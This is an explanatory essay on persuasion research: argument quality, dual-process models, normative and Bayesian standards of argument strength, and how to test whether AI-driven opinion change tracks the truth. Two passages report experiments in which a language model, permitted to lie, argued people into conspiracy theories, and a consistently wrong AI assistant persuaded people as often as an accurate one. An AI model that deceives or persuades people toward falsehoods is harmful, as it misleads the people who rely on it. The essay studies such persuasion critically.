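# Argument quality and opinion change: testing whether people are moved by good reasons

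## What the test claims

Persuasion research, a branch of psychology, studies how messages change what people think. A standard method is to give one group strong arguments for a conclusion, give another group weak arguments for the same conclusion from the same speaker, and measure how much further the first group moves toward the conclusion. This difference is the argument-quality effect. Argument quality means how well the reasons support the conclusion, judged by a standard set without looking at whether they persuade. The effect describes how listeners respond, but it could also be used more ambitiously, to test whether a change of opinion has any claim to be an improvement.

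In an imaginary country, 40% of adults think it is wrong to keep hens in cages. Over the next year, most adults talk to AI systems about food and farming, among other things, and the share rises to 50%. A government adviser wants to know whether people learned something or were swayed without learning anything. She can't find out from the polls, which would look the same either way, but she can run an experiment in which an AI system gives some people strong arguments against cages and others weak ones. If the strong arguments change opinions a good deal and the weak ones hardly at all, she has some evidence that the public was responding to reasons, though the strength of that evidence depends on assumptions the experiment does not test.

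### Tracking the truth

A person can come to a true belief without having learned it. This point goes back to Plato, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a lawyer who uses sophistry to persuade a jury of something that happens to be true. The same tricks would have persuaded the jurors if it had been false.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made this idea a condition on knowledge in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. Oxford Bibliographies' *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020) gives his second condition, that the person would believe the claim if it were true. Someone who satisfies both conditions tracks the truth. Suppose a traveller in the desert sees a mirage, walks towards it and happens to find water under a rock. He does not track the truth, because he would have believed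 just as firmly that there was water if there had been none.

Likewise, a change of opinion tracks the truth if it would not have happened, or would have gone the other way, had the truth been different. The ten-point change tracks the truth only if it would not have appeared had hens done perfectly well in cages.

Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, mainly because of far-fetched scenarios. A man with two good hands would still believe he had them if he were the handless victim of a deceiving demon. So on Nozick's condition, he knows that he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't such a victim, and it is odd to say both. This isn't a problem for the adviser, because she doesn't need a definition of knowledge and the alternatives that matter to her are ordinary (for example, that the hens suffer less than people think).

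### Three links

To get from the experiment to a truth-tracking change, the adviser needs three claims:

1. Listeners move further for better arguments than for worse ones.
2. True positions, or better ones where "true" is the wrong word, have better arguments available.
3. The arguments people actually hear are a fair sample of those available.

Together, these claims give the counterfactual that Nozick's condition requires. If the position were wrong, the better arguments would be on the other side, people would mostly hear those arguments, and their opinions would move the other way or stay the same. The strong-versus-weak experiment measures only how listeners respond to argument quality, not which side has the better arguments or who hears them.

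Each link can fail while the others hold. For example, listeners may not respond to arguments at all. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) recruited 207 undergraduates to read an interview with a university administrator who argued, in one version, that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. The administrator gave either two or six arguments and either praised or insulted undergraduates. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more when he gave six arguments, regardless of whether he was likable. Students who expected to discuss a different topic changed their opinions more when he was likable, regardless of how many arguments he gave. The number of arguments is only a rough measure of their quality. Still, a public that responded like the second group would be persuaded to sleep less by a likable official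 whether or not the advice was correct.

False claims may also have as many good-looking arguments as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and allowed the model to lie. The theories were overwhelmingly false. Yet in the first study, people who heard the case for a theory rated the strength of the arguments they heard at 4.11 out of 5, while people who heard the case against rated theirs at 3.84. The standard of quality could include a fact-check, so that invented evidence makes an argument bad. That would preserve the link between truth and good arguments but weaken the link between good arguments and opinion change, because people who cannot spot the inventions would no longer be responding to quality.

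People who are moved by good arguments can still be misled, even if nobody lies to them. In his essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander repeats an example from the journalist Tim Harford: tobacco companies sponsored accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking. A reader who weighed each study on its merits would have been persuaded by good arguments and still have given too little thought to cigarettes. The problem was the supply of arguments, meaning the ones people actually hear out of all those that exist.

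The size of the argument-quality effect also matters. Suppose strong arguments against cages move people 10 points and weak ones move them 8, an effect of 2 points. If the truth had been different and only the weak arguments had been available, the public would still have moved 8 points, four fifths of the original shift. If weak arguments moved people only 2 points, most of the shift would have disappeared. The adviser therefore has to check how far people move when the arguments are poor, as well as whether the effect is positive. Part of that movement may come from source cues, which are facts about the speaker, such as expertise, party or being an AI, that can move opinion independently of the reasons given. Part may come from the repetition effect, the rise in belief or agreement caused by encountering a claim again.

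### When people weigh arguments

Two theories from social psychology address when listeners respond to the quality of an argument and when they respond to something else. Both grew out of conflicting findings. By the 1970s, researchers had found that an expert speaker sometimes persuaded people better, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did worse. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed that much depends on elaboration, their word for how much a person thinks about the content of a message.

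Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a tax plan from the Secretary of the Treasury. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new rules. Another backs the plan because he finds the Secretary credible, or rejects it because he opposes any tax increase. They say that the first citizen takes the central route to an opinion, while the second takes the peripheral route and relies on a simple cue. A person needs both motivation and ability to take the central route. People are more motivated when a topic affects their own lives or when they enjoy thinking. They are less able when they are distracted or know little about the subject. The routes are the ends of a continuum, and the model holds that as people scrutinize the arguments more, the relative weight of cues falls.

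Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is similar but explains differently how much effort people put into judging a message. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, distinguish systematic processing, which is careful study of the available information, from heuristic processing, which applies learned rules of thumb such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness". People prefer the mode that takes less effort, but they also want to be confident in their judgement, and how confident depends on what is at stake. If a rule of thumb makes them confident enough, they stop. If it doesn't, and they have the time and knowledge, they study the arguments until they are. In this model the two modes can operate at the same time and add to each other, whereas in Petty and Cacioppo's model one gains influence as the other loses it.

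Both theories imply that argument quality should matter most when people think about the arguments. Strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion differ in their content, so a listener who has not examined the content has little basis for telling them apart. O'Keefe explains in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* that people who do examine it produce thoughts of their own in reply. Good evidence and sound reasoning tend to produce favourable thoughts, shoddy arguments produce objections, and the balance of those thoughts determines how far the person's opinion moves. The size of the argument-quality effect can therefore vary within the same public. People may show a large effect as attentive volunteers in an experiment and a small one when half-reading an AI's answer over breakfast.

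People can also think hard about a message without thinking fairly. Petty and Cacioppo allow for biased elaboration, in which a person's existing attitude steers the thoughts a message provokes. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe people who trust experts when the experts agree with them and find another rule when they don't. In Petty and Cacioppo's account, even a fair-minded listener who is trying to find the truth may fail.

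Both theories are disputed. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit the two models with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their day, but propose a single process instead. As Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* summarises it, people reason from whatever evidence they have, and cues seem to work differently from arguments only because experimenters made the cues short and easy and the arguments long. An expert's résumé that runs to several pages sways only people who are thinking deeply, just as an argument would. Other critics object that researchers have defined strong arguments as those that persuade, which would make the test circular. The single-process view does little to undermine the adviser's plan, since effort still determines how much of the harder material people take in.

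### Hope and doubt

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are rather good at evaluating what others tell them. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that humans have mechanisms of "open vigilance". They reject messages that clash with their beliefs, but change their minds if the source has earned their trust or gives good arguments. He expects such mechanisms on evolutionary grounds. In strategy+business' *The evolution of trust*, he says that if people were gullible, nothing would stop others from abusing their influence, so listeners would do better to ignore everyone, and human communication would collapse. The summary of his book, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, goes further, claiming that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail miserably.

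If that is right, a ten-point shift in a year is hard to attribute to mere propaganda. But a person who rejects whatever clashes with his beliefs is hard to correct as well as hard to fool, so being hard to fool doesn't show that someone tracks the truth. Mercier also treats trusted sources as a proper influence on belief alongside good arguments, which complicates the contrast the test relies on. O'Keefe similarly argues that relying on a credible expert can be quite rational where knowledge is specialised. Someone who follows a speaker with a good record may track the truth through that speaker while showing no argument-quality effect.

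Alexander's hope depends more on the nature of argument than on the people listening. He calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for the side that is right. Violence, rhetoric and stirring documentaries are symmetric, he says, because they work equally well for either side. Debate has this advantage under ideal conditions, which he doubts are ever fully met. At a minimum, he wants two people who have both chosen to take part, respect each other, stick to the subject, have no audience to impress and are each open to persuasion. A private conversation with an AI system meets some of these conditions, though hardly the last. Even when these conditions are met, he expects progress to be slow, because truth is a "weak signal" amid a lot of noise and people change their minds in small steps.

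Sceptics start by pointing out that cues take little effort to use. Mercier concedes that many strands of research, from social psychology to the study of cultural evolution, portray humans as conformists eager to follow prestigious leaders. Chaiken remembers knowing as a child that Kennedy was the man to vote for, because he looked better than Nixon. Petty and Cacioppo, whose theory gives arguments a real role in persuasion, note that change by the central route is difficult to bring about, and that constant reminders through repeated advertising and political posters may be enough to sell a product or win a vote. Harford concluded that facts are "toothless" and that correcting an error can even strengthen belief in it.

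That last claim has not held up well. Alexander reports that an attempt to replicate the original "backfire" finding failed, and that when the two teams then ran a larger study together, fact-checking generally did not backfire. He also points out that writers who say facts don't work expect facts to convince their readers. His point is fair, but it shows only that reasons sometimes move some people, which would be true even if strong arguments earned only 2 points out of 10 with the public.

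Newer evidence gives the sceptics better support. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In some conditions the adviser was an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer, and in others it was one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, a gap that Jones and colleagues do not treat as a real difference. The researchers chose hard questions (students in a trial run got 47% right with two options to choose from), so participants had little knowledge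 to test the arguments against. On the other hand, a conversation about hens resembles the condition without feedback, because nobody is told the correct answer afterwards.

### Reading the numbers

Studies of persuasion report opinion change in two main ways, the simpler of which is in points. If the share of adults who oppose cages goes from 40% to 50%, it has risen by 10 percentage points, or 25% of its starting value. When people give a rating from 0 to 100, a 10-point rise in the average may mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a few people moved a long way.

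The other is the standardised effect, written d or g, which is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. The g version includes a small correction for sample size. Dividing by the spread lets a reader compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 puts the average person who read strong arguments above 58% of those who read weak ones, and 0.5 puts that person above 69%.

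Costello and colleagues found that participants' average belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points, from 55 out of 100, after the AI argued against it. That is a 22% drop. They also report it as a standardised effect of 1.06, the drop divided by the spread of the starting beliefs, which is huge by convention. But dividing 12.1 by 1.06 gives a spread of only about 11 points. The spread was narrow because everyone had chosen a theory they were unsure about and so began near the middle. In a public whose opinions had a spread of 30 points, the same drop would be an effect of 0.4, and the beliefs of people with settled views might not fall as far.

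Averages can also mislead. In the same study, the AI raised belief in the theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against them. The sizes of these shifts were not statistically different, but 16% of the people it argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one.

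## Choosing a standard for a good argument

Someone has to sort arguments into strong and weak before the adviser can test them against each other. In the classic studies, ordinary readers did much of the sorting. Petty and Cacioppo used nine strong and nine weak short arguments for requiring American students to pass a comprehensive exam before they graduate. One strong argument was that average grades at Duke University had risen by 31% since it brought in such an exam, compared with 8% at similar schools without one. One weak argument was that the exam would make students more anxious.

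*Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, 2006) describes how the pair arrived at these labels. They drafted arguments they thought were strong or weak, asked people to rate the force of each one, and kept those whose ratings matched their own judgment. Then they asked a new group to think carefully about the arguments and write down their thoughts. An argument counted as strong if it drew mostly favourable thoughts about the exam, and weak if the thoughts were mostly unfavourable.

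### Strong by definition

O'Keefe objected that this procedure makes the main finding almost true by definition. The pretest has already established that people who think about the strong arguments react well to them. If a later experiment found that careful readers were no more persuaded by the strong arguments than by the weak ones, the researchers would conclude that their materials were faulty and keep the theory. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (van Enschot, Hustinx and Hoeken, 2002) quotes him comparing the finding to the discovery that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried."

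The comparison is a little unfair, because thoughts and opinions are different, and someone can list several points in favour of an exam and still not want to sit it. In their own experiment, van Enschot and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the balance of people's thoughts and their attitude, which is high but well short of 1. So the classic result could have come out differently, but it doesn't tell us much about good reasons.

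Defenders of the method can reply that it was never meant to explain what makes an argument good. Petty and Cacioppo needed materials that would show when people think about a message. If strong arguments persuade readers more than weak ones, the readers must have been attending to the content. Similarly, a teacher can check whether a class has read a novel by asking what colour the heroine's coat was, even though the question is trivial. Areni (2003), who wants a better theory, says in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion* that researchers in this tradition have generally treated argument quality as "an expedient methodological tool". O'Keefe quotes Petty and Cacioppo's admission that they "ignored the specific qualities" that make some arguments cogent. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, they describe arguments as information that bears on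 a person's "subjective determination of the true merits" of a position.

The reply works for their purpose but not for the adviser's. She wants to know whether people who think are moved by good reasons, and the thought-listing method assumes the answer. If her pretest readers believed in astrology, a horoscope condemning cages would count as a strong argument, and a public that shared their belief would show an argument-quality effect.

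The old results may still be useful. O'Keefe noticed that the classic strong arguments do seem better than the weak ones, with more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources, and he thought the most plausible hypothesis was that these qualities made them persuasive. Van Enschot and colleagues had two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, evaluate all eighteen arguments using a method by Schellens and Verhoeven, which gives each type of argument its own list of critical questions. For an argument that explains some fact, one question is whether another explanation is plausible. About 90% of the judges' answers were favourable and 3% unfavourable for the strong arguments, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak ones. The circular definition had therefore picked out arguments that were also better by a standard that doesn't depend on persuasion.

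*The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* analysed the weak arguments used in published experiments. It found that some described less favourable consequences than their strong counterparts, and others described consequences that didn't matter to the participants. An argument can have either feature without any fault in its reasoning.

### Desirable or probable

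Most of the exam arguments are that universities should adopt the exam because it will lead to some good result. Such an argument works only if the result is desirable and the exam is likely to produce it. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, showed that the classic materials mix these two conditions together. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how good or bad each consequence would be and how likely it was to follow. They rated the consequences in the strong arguments as more desirable than those in the weak ones, but saw no difference in how likely they were.

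The expert judges found the weak arguments worse on both desirability and probability, and van Enschot and colleagues concluded that Areni and Lutz's participants had missed the flaws that bear on probability. Areni and Lutz had themselves suggested that probability takes more effort to judge. Most people know at once whether they would like a higher salary, but to work out whether an exam would get them one, they have to think about evidence and other possible causes.

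This matters a great deal for the adviser's test. Suppose an AI system tells people that banning cages would make eggs safer to eat. A listener who asks only whether safer eggs would be good will move toward supporting a ban whether or not it would make eggs safer. She would move less if the promised benefit were less appealing, so her change of opinion depends on the argument's content, but not on whether the claim is true.

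Van Enschot and colleagues tested whether readers respond to probability. They gave 60 students at the University of Nijmegen an article about a new oral exam and kept the promised benefits the same in every version. The weak versions used flawed evidence. Grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam, but that university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. A teacher vouched for the improvement in his own teaching. The evidence on salaries came from a hotel and catering school. These flaws did not affect the students' attitudes, even among those who expected to take the exam themselves, and only 2 of the 302 thoughts they wrote down mentioned them. But a study with 30 readers on each side has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is about 0.7 or larger, so this one could easily have missed a moderate effect.

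Hustinx and colleagues then varied desirability and probability separately. Their 120 first-year students each read one of eight versions of an article supposedly due to appear in the university newspaper. Half read that the exam was coming to their own university the next year, and half that it was coming to Groningen in ten years. The exam's predicted effects were either better grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries, or more fear of failure, lectures fifteen minutes longer and faster job changes. The evidence for these effects was either solid (a large study, a large survey, results from six universities) or flimsy (one student, one teacher, one vocational college).

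On a seven-point scale, students who read about the desirable consequences rated the exam 3.96 on average and the others rated it 3.51, a statistically significant difference. Students who read solid evidence rated it 3.87 and those who read flimsy evidence rated it 3.60, a difference that was not significant. The students made 123 comments on the quality of the desirability arguments and 22 on the quality of the probability arguments. Whether the exam would affect them personally made no difference to either result, although the theory predicts that it should.

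At first the students didn't seem to have noticed the difference in evidence. When asked afterwards how likely the consequences were, they gave 2.63 out of 5 after solid evidence and 2.89 after flimsy evidence. So the researchers gave the same texts to another 120 students and asked for a rating straight after each argument. This time solid evidence scored 2.91 and flimsy evidence 2.55, a significant difference, so people could tell the two apart when prompted to examine each argument.

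The experiment doesn't quite show that people are moved by what they want rather than by what is likely. The two gaps, 0.45 and 0.27 points, are not reliably different, and the effect of better evidence could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7. The two contrasts also differed in size. Students rated the desirable consequences about 2 points above the undesirable ones on a five-point scale, whereas the better evidence raised their estimate of probability by at most about a third of a point. Most people would also call more fear of failure an argument against an exam rather than a weak argument for one.

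An argument-quality effect from materials like these could therefore come entirely from desirability. O'Keefe had expected people to respond to some features of a good argument and not to others. He cites evidence that even careful readers give a single example too much weight relative to statistics. The adviser should therefore hold the promised benefits constant and vary the evidence, at least when the dispute is about a fact. When the dispute is about what to do, people ought to care about desirability as well, so she needs to vary both the benefits and the evidence.

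### Standards that ignore persuasion

Argumentation theory, the study of how people ought to argue, offers the most developed alternative to the pretest. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, set out the three usual criteria. The premises should be acceptable, meaning that a reasonable audience could grant them; relevant, meaning that their truth counts in favour of the conclusion; and together sufficient to justify accepting the conclusion. Critical questions like Schellens and Verhoeven's turn these criteria into a checklist. For an appeal to an expert, the questions include whether the expert is speaking within their own field and whether other experts agree.

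The method needs trained people and a lot of their time, and theorists don't agree on one set of norms. O'Keefe thinks this agreement isn't necessary, because people who disagree about theory can often still agree that one argument is better than another. Value questions are harder. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, repeat an example about abortion: killing a living human being is always bad, abortion kills a living human being, so abortion is bad. Someone who already believes that a fetus is a living human being may find this adequate proof, while someone who doesn't will find it weak. The argument against cages that starts "it is wrong to make an animal suffer for cheaper food" has the same problem, and no checklist can determine whose view of the premise should count.

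A quicker method is to ask experts to rate the arguments directly. They may catch flaws that other readers miss, as the two judges did with the exam arguments. But two judges are few, and experts with strong views on farming may give higher ratings to arguments they agree with. The adviser could recruit experts from both sides of the cage debate, withhold the persuasion results from them, and use only the pairs that both sides rank in the same order. The remaining pairs would probably differ in evidence or logic, because the two sides are less likely to agree about arguments that differ mainly in their moral premises. Listeners' ratings can't replace the experts', since listeners can rate misleading AI arguments as stronger than honest ones.

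She could also have someone check the facts. This is slow when an AI system makes a dozen claims in a conversation, but it catches inventions that a reader can't. Accurate statements can still mislead, however. In *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006), O'Keefe points out that people judge an operation more favourably when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. Both statements would pass a fact-check. He also discusses evidence that people overestimate the dangers of smoking. A campaigner could rely on that mistake without stating a false figure, while a doctor who corrected it might lead more people to smoke. A fact-check also can't determine whether a true premise supports the conclusion, and it can't settle a premise like "animals matter morally".

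### Putting a number on an argument

Hahn and Oaksford propose a standard based on probability. On this Bayesian view, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, a listener has some degree of belief in a claim before hearing the argument (the prior) and should change it by an amount that depends on the evidence. One measure of the argument's force is the likelihood ratio: the probability of finding this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. The rule is simplest in odds:

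odds after the argument = odds before the argument × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the hens on a certain farm are under chronic stress, which means odds of 3 to 7. A strong argument would be that the flock tested positive on an imaginary hormone test that comes out positive for 80% of stressed flocks and 20% of unstressed ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her odds should become 12 to 7 and her belief should rise to 12/19, or about 63%. A weak argument would be that a visitor thought the hens looked miserable. If visitors say so about 60% of stressed flocks and 50% of unstressed ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, so her odds should become 3.6 to 7 and her belief should rise to only about 34%.

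Unlike the other standards, this one gives the adviser a benchmark for how far people should move. The strong argument should move this listener 33 points and the weak one 4, an argument-quality effect of 29. Suppose everyone in a group starts at 30%, and they end at 45% after the strong argument and 40% after the weak one. They pass the simple test, since the strong argument moved them further. But they treated the strong argument as if its ratio were 1.9 instead of 4, and the weak one as if it were 1.6 instead of 1.2, so they under-reacted to good evidence and over-reacted to poor evidence. A second group also starts at 30% but ends at 80% and 60%. Its effect of 20 points is much closer to the benchmark, but the weak argument, a visitor's impression, doubled its belief when it should have added only 4 points.

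She has to calculate the benchmark separately for each person. If half the public starts at 10% and half at 50%, the average is again 30%. After the strong argument, the first half should rise to 31% and the second to 80%, for an average of 55%. If she had applied the ratio to the average belief, she would have expected 63% and wrongly concluded that a rational public had changed its mind too little.

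The Bayesian standard also explains why arguments of the same form can differ so much in quality. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a textbook fallacy. Hahn and Oaksford compare it with the argument that a drug is safe because proper tests found no toxic effects, which has much the same form but is often good. If the drug were toxic, the tests would probably have shown it, whereas nobody has a test that would reliably show that ghosts don't exist. "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid but worthless as an argument, because it gives nobody a reason to change their degree of belief.

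The same arithmetic shows that an argument can be sufficient for one person and insufficient for another. If an argument is sufficient when it makes a claim more likely than not, someone who gives the claim a 30% chance beforehand needs a likelihood ratio above 2.3, and someone who gives it 10% needs a ratio above 9. Godden and Zenker show that whether a reason suffices always depends on the listener's prior and on a threshold that varies with the situation. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior, so people who start far apart can still agree on which argument is stronger. Hahn and Hornikx (2016), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, recommend combining the two approaches by putting the argument types of argumentation theory on a Bayesian foundation.

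The main difficulty is that somebody has to supply the numbers. Researchers can measure the error rates of tests on flocks of hens, but many arguments concern single events, such as who killed Kennedy, and for those the ratio is a matter of judgement. Critics such as the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton say that this demands more exactness than anyone has. Hahn and Oaksford answer that the numbers can be as coarse as the problem allows, and that an analyst can check how much the result depends on them. In the example it depends on them a good deal. If the hormone test's ratio could be between 2 and 8, belief should end up between 46% and 77%, and the adviser could fault people for under-reacting only if their beliefs moved very little. A message containing several arguments is harder still to assess, because she can multiply their ratios only if they provide independent evidence, which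 two newspaper reports of the same hormone test do not.

People may also have good reason to move less than the benchmark. If the listener is only 80% sure that the test really came out positive, she should end at about 52% instead of 63%. Godden and Zenker handle such partial acceptance with a version of the rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, extend the approach to the speaker's reliability. But an adviser who takes every number from the listener's own beliefs will learn only whether the listener is consistent. Someone convinced that all hormone tests are fraudulent can consistently ignore them. To find out whether people track the truth, the adviser has to use likelihoods that match how often the tests are actually right.

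Godden and Zenker cite experiments in which people's sensitivity to the strength of arguments matched what probability theory prescribes. Wong, at the London School of Economics, tested the Bayesian account against Petty and Cacioppo's by asking participants how strongly a fictitious character would believe a claim after hearing evidence. Argument quality mattered whether or not the character was thinking hard, contrary to what one would expect from Petty and Cacioppo's model. But people may reason in a more orderly way about a character in a story than when they change their own minds.

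The Bayesian standard only partly covers arguments about values. For arguments about what to do, Hahn and Oaksford add decision theory, which weighs each outcome by its probability and by how much the person cares about it. This explains why "legalising cannabis will lead to more heroin use" is a stronger objection than "legalising cannabis will lead to more people listening to reggae", even if both outcomes are equally likely. But the calculation takes the person's values as given. If an AI system persuades someone to care more about hens, there is no likelihood ratio from which to work out how far he should have moved.

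The adviser should use more than one standard for the factual side of the debate over cages. She can check the premises first, then have experts from both camps rank the arguments, and calculate Bayesian benchmarks for the few arguments that rest on measurable error rates. She needs to settle on her standards before she sees which arguments persuade people.

### Does arguing well persuade?

The experiment would have little point if good argument and persuasion usually conflicted. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), O'Keefe used his own reviews of earlier experiments to examine whether speakers are less persuasive when they follow practices that argumentation theorists recommend. The last column of the table converts his correlations into standardised effects, assuming groups of equal size.

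| What the speaker did | Studies | Correlation with persuasion | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the conclusion instead of leaving it out | 17 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Made the conclusion more specific | 18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Identified the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Spelled out the supporting arguments more fully | 18 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Refuted opposing arguments instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
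| Mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them | 65 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The effects were small, but all the recommended practices helped. O'Keefe cautiously concludes that speakers don't have to choose between arguing responsibly and persuading people, at least with these basic practices.

This is encouraging for people who have to argue in public, but less so for the adviser. The practices concern how openly a speaker argues, and a speaker can follow all of them while defending a false claim. A tobacco company, for example, can state its conclusion, name its sources and rebut its critics. Naming sources may also have persuaded people by lending the speaker authority rather than by giving them a reason. The experiments mostly used sources that people would consider good, and the few studies of poor sources gave inconsistent results.

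The one negative result is more favorable to her position than it looks. O'Keefe regards mentioning an objection without answering it as close to an evasion of the speaker's duty to defend a claim. But an unanswered objection gives a listener a reason to doubt the conclusion, and on average listeners in those 65 studies were persuaded a little less.

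## Comparing strong and weak arguments

Once the adviser has sorted her arguments into strong and weak, she can use the design of a classic experiment. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listen to a recording that called for a compulsory exam in the final year. The students thought they were rating its sound quality. They were told that the university's new chancellor had asked for policy proposals, which a campus radio station might broadcast. Each student listened through headphones in a cubicle, and all of them heard the same man recommend the same exam.

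Half the students read that the new policies would start the following year, so they might have to take the exam themselves, and half that the policies would start in ten years. Half believed the recording came from a report by a local high school class, and half that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. Finally, half heard eight strong arguments and half eight weak ones. The strong arguments relied on data, such as test scores that had stopped falling at universities with the exam. The weak ones relied more on opinion and anecdote. One was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

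Everyone received the same number of arguments because a large number can persuade people by itself. In Chaiken's experiment with two or six arguments, a student could have noticed that there were a lot of them without thinking about any. Simply Psychology describes a later experiment, from 1984, that supports this. People with little at stake changed their opinions more when they received more arguments, almost regardless of how good the arguments were.

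Afterwards the students gave their opinion of the exam on several scales. The researchers combined these into a standardised score, on which one point is roughly one standard deviation. The last column of the table shows the strong-argument score minus the weak-argument score.

| Exam starts | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Argument-quality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
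| Next year | High-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
| In ten years | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| In ten years | High-school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

When the exam was a year away, strong arguments produced about 1.1 more agreement than weak ones on average, and the source made a difference of only 0.1. When it was ten years away, the source made a difference of 0.7 and argument quality a difference of 0.3. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts this pattern, and differences in memory don't seem to explain it. Students recalled more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones, but those who recalled more did not agree more.

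The effect of 0.3 among students with little at stake was not statistically significant. With only about 36 of these students on each side of the comparison, the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.8, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the arguments.

About two years after the main experiment, the researchers also surveyed 18 students who had heard no recording. Their average was −0.18, which gives a rough baseline. Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments moved opinion about 0.8 toward the exam and weak arguments moved it about 0.3 away. Among those with little at stake who thought the recording came from the Carnegie Commission, strong arguments moved opinion 0.58 toward the exam and weak ones moved it 0.43. At face value, weak arguments produced about three quarters of the shift that strong ones did. These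 figures are imprecise because each group had about 18 students, and only the two groups that heard strong arguments for next year's exam differed reliably from the baseline. But they show why the adviser needs a group that hears no arguments to measure how far weak arguments move people.

### The average gap and what changes it

The adviser's test depends first on the main effect, which is the average gap between strong and weak arguments. In the exam experiment, this gap was 0.72. The theory also predicts an interaction, in which the gap widens as people think more. The gap was about 1.1 for one half of the students and 0.3 for the other, a difference of 0.8.

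An interaction is harder to measure precisely than a main effect. It is the difference between two differences, each estimated from half the sample, so its margin of error is twice as large. With 145 students, the true interaction could plausibly have been between about 0.15 and 1.4.

In 2015 Carpenter combined 134 effects from studies that compared strong and weak arguments under different kinds of processing. According to Simply Psychology, the advantage of strong arguments was larger when people took the central route, as the theory predicts. The advantage was weaker in studies that measured opinions both before and after the message, the design that most resembles the adviser's problem. Ratings of each manipulation's strength did not reliably predict the size of its effect, although one would expect stronger manipulations to have larger effects.

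An older review, Stiff's (1985) *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, gives some idea of how much of the effect remains when people don't care. It combined 31 estimates, covering about 4,700 people, of how much supporting information adds to a message's persuasiveness. The correlation was 0.12 when people had little involvement in the topic, 0.19 when they had moderate involvement and 0.32 when they had high involvement. These correspond to standardised effects of about 0.24, 0.39 and 0.68. The effect among uninvolved people was therefore roughly a third of the effect among highly involved people, a proportion similar to that in the exam experiment.

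The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Many of the studies varied the amount of evidence or the number of arguments in a message rather than their quality. Few of the studies manipulated involvement, so for most, Stiff had five doctoral students judge how much the topic would have mattered to the participants. His high- and low-involvement groups therefore differ in topic as well as involvement.

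Stiff found that the correlation between a source's credibility and persuasion rose from 0.12 at low involvement to 0.25 at moderate involvement, then fell to 0.06 at high involvement. He thought this counted against Petty and Cacioppo. He read them as claiming that people must choose between studying the arguments and relying on cues such as credibility, so cues should matter most to people who care least. He concluded that moderately involved people can attend to both the speaker and the arguments, and that only highly involved people have to choose.

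Petty and three colleagues published a reply in 1987, and Stiff and Boster responded. In the 1986 version of Petty and Cacioppo's theory, a reader between the two routes can use both. That answers part of the objection but doesn't explain why a cue should gain influence as people begin to think more. However, there is little evidence that cues do gain influence this way. The curve is based on ten estimates, and two of those, from 159 people, are for high involvement. Stiff had also left out a study in which the more credible source did worse.

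### The replication dispute

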